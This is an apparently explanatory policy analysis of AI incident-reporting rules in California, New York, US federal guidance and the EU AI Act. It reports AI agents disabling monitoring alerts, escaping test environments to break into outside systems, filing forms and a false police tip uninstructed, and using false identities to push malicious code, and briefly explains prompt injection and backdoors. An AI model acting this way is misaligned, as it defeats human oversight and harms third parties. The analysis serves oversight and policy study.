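The exception for tests would probably not have helped OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and the July test measured hacking ability. A developer could still argue that a hacking test encourages a model to get past the controls around it, and the statute does not specify how closely a test's purpose must match the model's behavior.

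The clearest candidate for a reportable incident came to light in October. According to the Associated Press' account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were not in a test of deception, and the monitoring was OpenAI's own. It is still unclear whether disabling a monitor counts as deception, and whether the behaviour showed a materially increased risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. The developer is the first to answer both questions about its own model, and it has an obvious interest in answering no.

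### When the deadline starts

The two laws differ more in procedures than in definitions. The figures for New York come from the RAISE Act and its codified reporting section, New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
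| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Summaries of risk from internal use, large developers only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
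| Annual summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

California does not define "discover". In the Medicare case, the moment of discovery could be when a search first flagged the run, when an OpenAI analyst read the record or when a lawyer classified the breach. Because the deadline runs from discovering "the critical safety incident", a developer could also argue that it has not discovered one until it decides that the event meets the definition, which would leave it with no deadline if it never decides.

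New York's wording mostly closes this gap, because the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough facts for a reasonable belief, even without a formal conclusion. But the wording doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had "learned" what its on-call staff knew after the alert of 27 June.

If both laws had covered the police tip and the Medicare breach, and each company had told the state on the day it told the victim, Anthropic would have met California's deadline for the police tip but missed New York's, because it took nine days. OpenAI would have missed both deadlines for the Medicare breach.

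The 24-hour rule applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents. A developer that sees a serious danger coming has no duty to warn anyone under this rule if there has been no injury or deception. In both states, a report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more later, but it doesn't have to.

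The summaries of risk from internal use could give the state some earlier warnings. But a developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, not individual events. The warning signs that OpenAI saw in May would have appeared in a summary only if the company had treated them as part of such an assessment.

### Whether the bar is too high

Critics argue that the threshold excludes the most important warnings, since a regulator can do more about a model that has escaped its controls than about one that has already killed 50 people. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Newsom should have accepted Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. Newsom's office replied to Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. However, the statute requires an annual review only of its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier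 developer and a large frontier developer. That review can lead to recommendations about who must report, but the statute provides no similar review of what they must report.

OpenAI has also asked California to require monitoring of models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, but not the police tip or the visa forms, where the models didn't bypass any security controls. Engadget mentions no duty to report what the monitoring finds. It calls the proposal a reversal, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* disputes that, noting that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom asked for state rules to match federal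 and international ones and did not mention SB 53 by name.

The case for a high bar is that it keeps reports few, clear and enforceable. A death or an injury is easier to establish than an agent's departure from its instructions, and a company should know in advance when it risks a fine. This is a fair defence of the three limbs that require harm, but not of the deception limb, which is as vague as anything the critics propose. A trigger can also be clear without requiring harm. Whether a model entered an outside organisation's system without permission is usually a question of fact, and a rule requiring companies to report such entry would have covered most of the 2026 cases.

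The concern that regulators would receive too many reports looks weaker after 2026. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If each of the four developers that disclosed incidents this year reported 80 incidents a year, the state would receive 320 reports, or about six a week, which an office with a few specialists could read. This estimate is rough because it relies on one side's account of one company, and a rule that also covered near misses or ordinary customers' agents could produce far more reports.

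SB 53 also fails by its own standard if it produces too few reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. It supports the law but says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If dozens of losses of control occur in a year and none is clearly reportable, the law produces little of that evidence.

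The state has had to seek the information by other means. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, and he says in his complaint that OpenAI answered with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and notified the organisations affected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the suit relies on public nuisance and unfair business practices law, neither of which requires a reportable incident. SB 53 also lets the attorney general seek a fine when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework, so the state can take some action even when an incident falls below the reporting threshold.

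### What secrecy protects and what it denies the public

Both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from their public-records laws. California's legislature explained in the statute that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern is valid because a full account of the Hugging Face break-in, filed in July, could have described a software flaw that other organisations had not yet repaired. The summaries may also describe unreleased models that competitors would like to know about.

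This reasoning supports secrecy while a flaw is unfixed or an investigation is under way. It justifies withholding a report years later much less well, yet neither exemption expires. New York's exemption may also contain a drafting error, because it protects internal-use assessments made under section 1421 of the act, while the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. Someone requesting the summaries could argue that the exemption does not apply.

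Victims lose the most, because neither law requires the developer to tell the organisation or person its model harmed. California lets officials pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but not to a private company such as Hugging Face or a foreign agency such as Services Australia. New York's office may share reports with other governmental entities, but the law makes no provision for sharing them with private victims.

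The public receives only an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, which in California goes to the legislature and the governor. With so few developers covered, the state may have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous. The summaries will not let customers compare companies or outside researchers check whether a company reported an event that later became known. The public has learned far more about the 2026 incidents from voluntary disclosures, journalists and victims than these summaries are likely to contain.

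### Where reporting stood in November 2026

Developers and members of the public can now submit incidents confidentially through California's reporting portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It has not published a count on the portal's page, and no public record shows that a developer has filed a critical safety incident report. The first annual summary, due from 1 January 2027, may show whether any have.

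New York opened its portal on 10 November 2026 so that large developers could register before the law takes effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state will publish a list of the large developers that file the required disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) also lets New York's office add reporting requirements by regulation, so the office might be able to ask for more without a new statute.

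California would need new legislation to widen its reporting duty. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of extending it to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Their report, announced on 18 November, recommends wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations have no legal force until legislators pass a bill.

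The wider trigger matters more than the shorter deadline. A developer that uses all the time allowed would report 13 days sooner under a 48-hour limit. But under the present definition, the Medicare breach would not have required a report under either deadline.

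## US federal practice: reporting loss of control and near misses

Most of the incidents that fell below California's threshold would fit a federal definition published on 16 October 2026, because it depends on what an AI agent did, not on how much harm followed. The definition has no legal force. It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. NIST wrote them with the NSA, an intelligence agency, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A week before their release, a White House task force had told AI developers that reporting incidents was not optional. The document calls AI "super intelligence", a term that a recent executive order tells agencies to use in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

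### What counts as a control incident

A control incident happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. It can happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

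So an event can do no harm and still be a full incident. In July the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute set advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge and found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. This would still be a control incident, because the agent had already gone beyond its task when it contacted the maintainer. If a live monitor had blocked its first message, the event would have been a near miss. (The institute had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for products on sale.)

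By contrast, the federal definition does not cover the benefits agent's error in the earlier example, where it stopped 1,200 payments because it misread monthly wages as weekly ones. The agent was carrying out its instructions, though badly, and it broke no limit.

Anthropic's visa-form incident fits the definition fairly well. Nobody had told the model to submit the real form when the practice copy failed, so the action was uninstructed. The operator may never have explicitly prohibited using the real website, but supplying a practice copy implies that limit, and the definition includes implicit limits. The three agencies also list unauthorised communications with outside parties as examples of control incidents, which strengthens the case for counting the false police tip too.

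It is unclear what counts as "significant". A developer could call 20 unprocessed applications insignificant, while an official could call the same event significant because an AI model had repeatedly filed false paperwork with a government. NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores as future work and for now advise each organisation to set its own criteria. Two developers could therefore both follow the guidance and still classify the same event differently.

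NSA's announcement (2026) describes control incidents more loosely than the published definition does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". An agent that escapes its test environment but affects nothing outside it meets the definition but perhaps not this description. Anyone who turns the guidance into a rule will have to work from the definition.

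### Actions that an attacker directs

The guidance calls an action "uninstructed" only when neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Suppose a travel company's agent reads a hotel review containing hidden text that tells any AI reading it to email customers' passport scans to a stranger, and the agent sends them. This attack is called a prompt injection. The three agencies would treat the agent's action as instructed because an attacker directed it, even though nobody at the company wanted the scans sent. They treat the actions of a backdoored model, which someone has secretly altered to misbehave on cue, the same way.

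The agencies' reason is that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The two kinds also need different investigations, as Eurasia Review points out. After the passport theft, the company should look for whoever wrote the review and stop the agent from obeying text it finds on web pages. If there had been no hidden text, the developer would have to find out why its model emailed passports to a stranger and whether other copies might do the same.

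In TechRadar, the security executive who counted the 2026 incidents calls the exclusion a blind spot. His complaint is reasonable from the customers' side, since they lose their passport scans whatever the cause. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because a company may need weeks to establish the cause, while a useful report has to arrive early. An agent may have read thousands of web pages, any of which could have contained a hostile instruction, and a developer that would rather not admit to a loss of control has a motive to look for one. A reporting rule could avoid these problems by using the agent's behaviour as the trigger and leaving the cause for a later update.

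A single incident could also include both instructed and uninstructed actions. The footnote on prompt injection says only that such actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident. If the hidden text asked for one passport scan and the agent disabled a monitor to send it, disabling the monitor might well count as uninstructed.

### What developers should record and report

The agencies want developers to keep enough evidence to reconstruct what an agent did. According to National Law Review, this evidence includes model weights and intermediate versions, test environments, network logs, and time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs of the agent's actions and written reasoning. Developers should also keep records of the actions that their controls rejected, which matter especially for near misses because there may be no other trace of them. Humans should verify the key facts, using AI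 models from outside the family involved as a cross-check, and investigators should find out whether similar agents took part or failed in the same way.

Before restarting, the developer should show that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. A replay might have exposed the remaining weakness before OpenAI resumed the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But that would have required someone to treat the agents' earlier takeover of the software server as an incident in its own right.

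Developers should report to those affected, the government and the public. The developer should first notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including organisations it only passed through to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. The voluntary text is broader here than the California and New York laws, which require no notice to victims. The developer should then meet any legal duty to report to the government. After that, it can voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why, rather than only on which systems it compromised. Finally, it should inform the public where appropriate and, as The Vanguard USA reports, as early as feasible.

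The agencies also recommend a channel for outsiders to tell a developer about its own agents. Hugging Face, for instance, identified the intruder before OpenAI did.

National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the list of evidence to keep with their privacy obligations and deletion schedules before an incident happens. It also notes that the document does not address legal privilege, which protects some internal investigations from disclosure in court. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents also raised the conflict with privacy, because investigators need prompts and outputs that may contain other people's sensitive information.

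### Whether the White House instruction binds anyone

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October. Its mandate includes a review of how agencies learn about AI breaches and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa forms and the police tip, the task force declared that AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm. It called this a critical national security duty and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

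The statement specified no consequences for companies that failed to report. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that it specifies no penalties for late reports or missing repairs. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that Axios, which first published the statement, described no means of checking compliance. A White House task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one, because that takes a statute or a regulation made under a statute. Clayton's later remarks are consistent with there being no such duty yet. On 17 October he said that the public wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat", but MeriTalk's report of the same interview describes mandatory reporting as something the task force was still considering.

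The instruction may still have indirect force. The task force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Clayton has said that consumer protection and product liability laws already cover harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The voluntary practices could gain force through the same laws. A law firm predicts in National Law Review that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, so a company that ignored them might have to justify that decision in court. No judge has yet ruled on the question.

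The October statement gave companies little detail about how to comply. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. Michael was still reporting progress on 12 November, when he spoke about setting national standards for incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force has to send the president recommendations within 120 days of its creation, by about 1 February 2027. Michael will have to decide whether prompt injection attacks count as incidents, since the October statement covered incidents in general and the guidance a week later left these attacks out.

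### Proposals in Congress

Congress could pass the missing statute. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. If "security incident" has its usual cybersecurity meaning, in which a system is the target, the bill would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face but probably not the visa forms. It would not apply to developers without large Pentagon contracts. Bills that do not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

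The next Congress may be more willing. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says that Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so an AI bill would need at least four Republican senators. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could attract majorities of that size, though he calls them less than clear. He also suggests attaching AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. He advocates AI safety laws, and his vote estimates are guesses about members who have not yet taken their seats.

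### How far a duty should extend to near misses

Supporters of mandatory reporting disagree about how serious an event must be before it has to be reported. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, favours wider coverage. It notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and the developers themselves. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, and left important questions open. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, prefers voluntary reporting for less serious events.

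The number of reports is a serious concern. A small office could read the 320 reports a year that four developers might file about losses of control. If near misses were 300 times as common, the upper estimate from medicine, the same companies would file another 96,000 a year, or about 260 a day. Nobody knows the true ratio for AI agents, and it may be far lower. But a regulator could not read anywhere near that many reports individually, and it would do better to ask for totals by type, with a full account of only a few.

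The federal definition also narrows the dispute. The warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, were not near misses in the federal sense, because the agents had already broken their limits. A duty to report only control incidents would have covered them. A near-miss scheme would mostly add attempts that the controls stopped. Reports of these attempts can show which controls are under strain, but they are less urgent, and a voluntary scheme could collect them if developers trusted it.

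The reports would also have to be comparable. Eurasia Review proposes a common record that sets out the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and what effects followed. Developers could then check whether another developer's near miss could happen in their own tests.

### What aviation gives pilots in return for candour

Clayton has compared his task to the early regulation of aviation, when the government promoted flying and safety together. Aviation also has the best-known system meant to keep honest reports from being used against the people who make them. A pilot who climbs to 11,000 feet when air traffic control had cleared her only to 10,000 can describe the mistake to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone her for details. They then remove her name, return the identifying strip of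 the form to her with a time stamp, and put the anonymous account into a searchable public database.

Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations bars the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using her report to punish her, except for accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation, but under its Advisory Circular 00-46 it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must have had no finding of a violation in the previous five years. She must also have sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have, and she can use the time-stamped strip to prove this.

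This protection, though called "immunity", covers only penalties from one regulator and does not stop an injured passenger from suing. Alongside voluntary reporting, aircraft operators must immediately notify federal accident investigators of any accident and of certain listed events, including a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even when nobody is hurt. Aviation therefore also has a behaviour-based trigger for the most serious failures, and uses voluntary reports for the rest.

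Part of this would transfer to AI more easily than the rest. NIST sets standards and does not fine AI developers, so it could hold confidential reports much as NASA does.

Anonymity works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them and they make similar mistakes, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Even without naming the company, a report that an agent escaped from a hacking test through a flaw in a package server would identify OpenAI to anyone in the industry. Removing enough detail to hide the company could also remove what others need to learn from the incident.

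The reporters also differ. A pilot files her own report to protect her licence, while an AI company would file through lawyers who must consider investors, customers and rivals. A scheme open to individual engineers would be closer to aviation's if it also protected them from their employers. Aviation's scheme also forgives inadvertent mistakes. A developer may not intend an agent's escape, but restarting the tests after a warning is a deliberate decision, and the kind a regulator would most want to hear about.

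Above all, one federal agency can't promise an AI company the protection that the aviation regulator promises pilots who report incidents. California's attorney general cited OpenAI's own admissions when he sued the company, and other developers' lawyers have probably noticed. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will also be the department's main contact with the White House task force. A developer that reports an incident to the White House therefore has to assume that prosecutors may read the report.

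The administration has begun to discuss relief from liability, but accounts disagree about who would receive it. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed official, that the White House task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies when AI-driven attacks overwhelm their defences. CNA's account, from an administration spokesperson, is closer to Geller's because it concerns operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.

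Whether the relief would affect reporting by developers depends on which account is right. On Geller's account, the relief would help a company in Hugging Face's position but leave OpenAI as exposed as before. On Bloomberg's, a developer could tell federal agencies about a break-in with less fear that they would punish it, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress would have to pass a law to limit those suits. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats also expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

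## The European Union: serious incidents and compulsory logs

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires incident reporting and, unlike the California and New York laws, also requires some systems to keep logs. It has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants, scores credit, decides who gets public benefits or sorts emergency patients, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

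Most of the duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

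### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death meets the definition. Near misses do not count, because one of these outcomes must have occurred.

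The table gives the deadline for a first report, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident. The deadlines for high-risk systems come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, which contains the amended legal text. Those for general-purpose models come from the Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act.

| Outcome | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
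|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread | 15 days |

Roughly, a breach is widespread if it harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. These deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73, a developer must report immediately once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first.

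### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log must cover events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and let the deployer supervise its operation. The Act leaves the contents of the log to the developer, except for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric data. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance document, applies this list to every high-risk system. A hospital that followed it would have to log a reference database for its triage software, which might not have one.

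Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. That minimum would have been long enough to investigate the Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported after 83 days, but not Anthropic's 19 visa forms if they date from August 2025, about 13 months before the company found them.

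Article 72 requires the developer to plan how it will collect and analyse data on its system's performance, and to do so throughout the system's life. The Act does not require live monitoring, and a periodic review of data from hospitals could be enough. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, three months before the first postponed duties begin (European Commission, *Article 72*).

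### A death in an emergency department

Suppose that in September 2028, after all the postponed duties have begun, a hospital uses an AI system launched that year to sort emergency patients. The system gives each patient a score from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait). On the evening of 1 September, a woman of 58 arrives with what she thinks is indigestion. The system scores her 4, and she dies of a heart attack in the waiting room just after midnight. Assume for now that the software does not legally count as a medical device.

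A detailed log would show that at 20:14 the software received her age, pulse and complaint but no oxygen reading, because a bedside monitor had lost its connection. It would also show the software's version, the score of 4 and the staff code of the nurse who accepted it at 20:15. On 9 September, a doctor reviewing the death notices the blank field and suspects that the software treats a missing reading as normal. If the log held only times and scores, the doctor would have no reason to suspect the software.

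Even the detailed log does not show whether the nurse noticed the blank or thought she was allowed to overrule the score. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are therefore insufficient. It also proposes a minimum record of how people and software interact, because many serious failures come from how they divide the work.

The developer has 10 days to report a death, but the starting date is unclear. Article 73 counts from when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. If the hospital became aware when the patient died on 2 September, the deadline is 12 September. If it became aware when the doctor suspected the software on 9 September, the deadline is 19 September. If only the developer's knowledge counts, and the hospital called the developer on 10 September, the deadline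 is 20 September.

The best available guide is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). Its summary of the deadlines refers only to the developer's awareness, which suggests 20 September, although another passage also mentions the deployer. The earliest date is the least plausible, because a death is not a serious incident under the Act until someone has reason to connect it with an AI system. Under that reading, there is no limit on the detection delay, which is seven days here.

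**Who reports to whom.** The hospital must immediately tell the developer, then any importer or distributor, and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the developer does not answer within another 24 hours, the hospital takes over the developer's reporting duties. Otherwise, the developer reports to the authority in the country where the death occurred, and that country notifies the Commission. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the patient's family.

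The Omnibus changed who receives incident reports for some systems. If the developer had built the triage software on its own general-purpose model, it would report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and the AI Office would inform the national authority.

The European Commission proposes a "but for" test, under which an AI system's malfunction caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred in the same form without it. Indirect causes count. In one of its examples, an AI system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would have been easy to find.

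In the hospital case, the developer can test part of the causal chain by entering a low oxygen reading into a copy of the software. If the score changes from 4 to 2, the blank field probably caused the wait. Whether the wait caused the death is a medical question that can't be settled from logs. If prompt treatment saves 30% of patients in her condition, she would probably have died anyway. Under the draft, it seems to be enough that the harm would "more probably" not have occurred, or that this was "reasonably likely". A 30% chance of survival might meet only the second, looser standard.

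For a death, however, Article 73 requires a report as soon as the developer or deployer suspects a causal link, so the developer has to report before doctors determine whether the system caused the death. The difficulty of proving causation matters more later, for example in a recall or a lawsuit.

The developer could also blame the nurse, since the draft excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors. If the instructions warned staff never to accept a score with a blank field, that defence has some merit. But busy staff who trust their software will predictably miss some blanks, and the draft covers foreseeable misuse.

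Causation is harder to judge when the evidence is statistical. Suppose 10 patients a year used to die after being told to wait, and 15 die in the year after the hospital installs the system. If the system caused the whole increase, it accounts for 5 of the 15 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one is only a third. A developer that assessed each death separately, using the "more probable" standard, would report none of them. Monitoring under Article 72 could reveal the increase, but only if the developer compares death rates before and after installation.

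The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. EU product-safety law allows it to restrict, withdraw or recall a product that presents a serious risk. It can examine the developer's documentation and training data, and it can see the source code if this is necessary to check compliance and other methods have failed, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. Seven days is rarely long enough to establish why a patient died, so the first measure would probably be temporary, such as requiring staff to check every score with a missing reading.

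Meanwhile, the developer must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. In the draft, this includes software updates to the parts involved and changes to log files. The developer doesn't need the authority's permission, so it can save a copy of the faulty version, notify the authority and repair the software the same day.

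Software that assesses individual patients from clinical data will often count as a medical device. In that case, Article 73 requires an AI Act report only for breaches of fundamental-rights law. The developer would instead report the death under the Medical Device Regulation, which also allows 10 days. If the investigation found that the software systematically gave women lower priority than men with the same symptoms, the developer would probably also owe an AI Act report to the authority the country had chosen for that purpose. The European Commission promises an example of such a case in its draft but leaves the space for it blank.

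### What applies now

The Omnibus clearly postponed logging, log retention and the hospital's duty to alert the developer, because Articles 12, 19 and 26 are in the part of the Act that it delayed. Its effect on monitoring and incident reports is disputable. Articles 72 and 73, which set these two duties, are in a different chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026, so Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, treats both as already in force.

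But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A developer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. For Article 72, this reading is the more convincing one, because the article requires developers to monitor compliance with technical requirements that do not yet apply. Article 73 could operate without those requirements, so the case for applying it now is stronger.

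The original Act delayed the monitoring and incident-reporting duties for AI in products until August 2027. Digital Policy Alert concludes that, if both duties are in force, the Omnibus brought them forward by a year for these systems, although it was meant to give companies more time. The Commission does not appear to have resolved the conflict publicly. For now, a developer that learns of a death would be safer reporting it.

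Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems already on the market generally come under the high-risk rules only after a significant change in design, so a hospital could use the same triage software for years without the new duties applying.

The guidance is also late. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It took comments on the draft and its report form until 7 November, and does not appear to have published a final version of either. The separate form for general-purpose models has been available since 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

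### General-purpose models

The reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Article 55 requires their developers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, so the Code's deadlines matter. The Code also asks for an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

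OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta declined. Meta still has the duty under Article 55 but can show compliance by other means. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine or formal proceeding under this power appears to have become public.

The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches fits the 2026 incidents better than anything in the American state laws, because it applies even without an injury or a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the Code covered that breach, OpenAI would have had to tell the AI Office by 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

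It is uncertain whether the Code covers the Hugging Face break-in. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act did not apply to the unreleased prototype behind the break-in. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The exception for real-world testing seems meant for planned trials, so it may not cover an agent that escapes onto the internet, even though the agent is acting in the real world. The California and New York laws avoid this problem by covering internal use.

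### How broad the trigger is

Under Article 3(49), a breach of fundamental-rights law does not have to be "serious", unlike the other three outcomes. Read literally, the definition could make very small errors reportable. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects a fundamental right and requires personal data to be accurate, so one wrong entry made by a credit-scoring system might qualify. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of undefined or vague terms in the definition.

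The European Commission proposes to count a breach as a serious incident only if it significantly interferes with fundamental rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. It argues that without this filter, authorities would receive reports that require no action. The concern is reasonable, but the Act does not mention scale and guidance cannot change a statute, so a court could adopt a broader reading.

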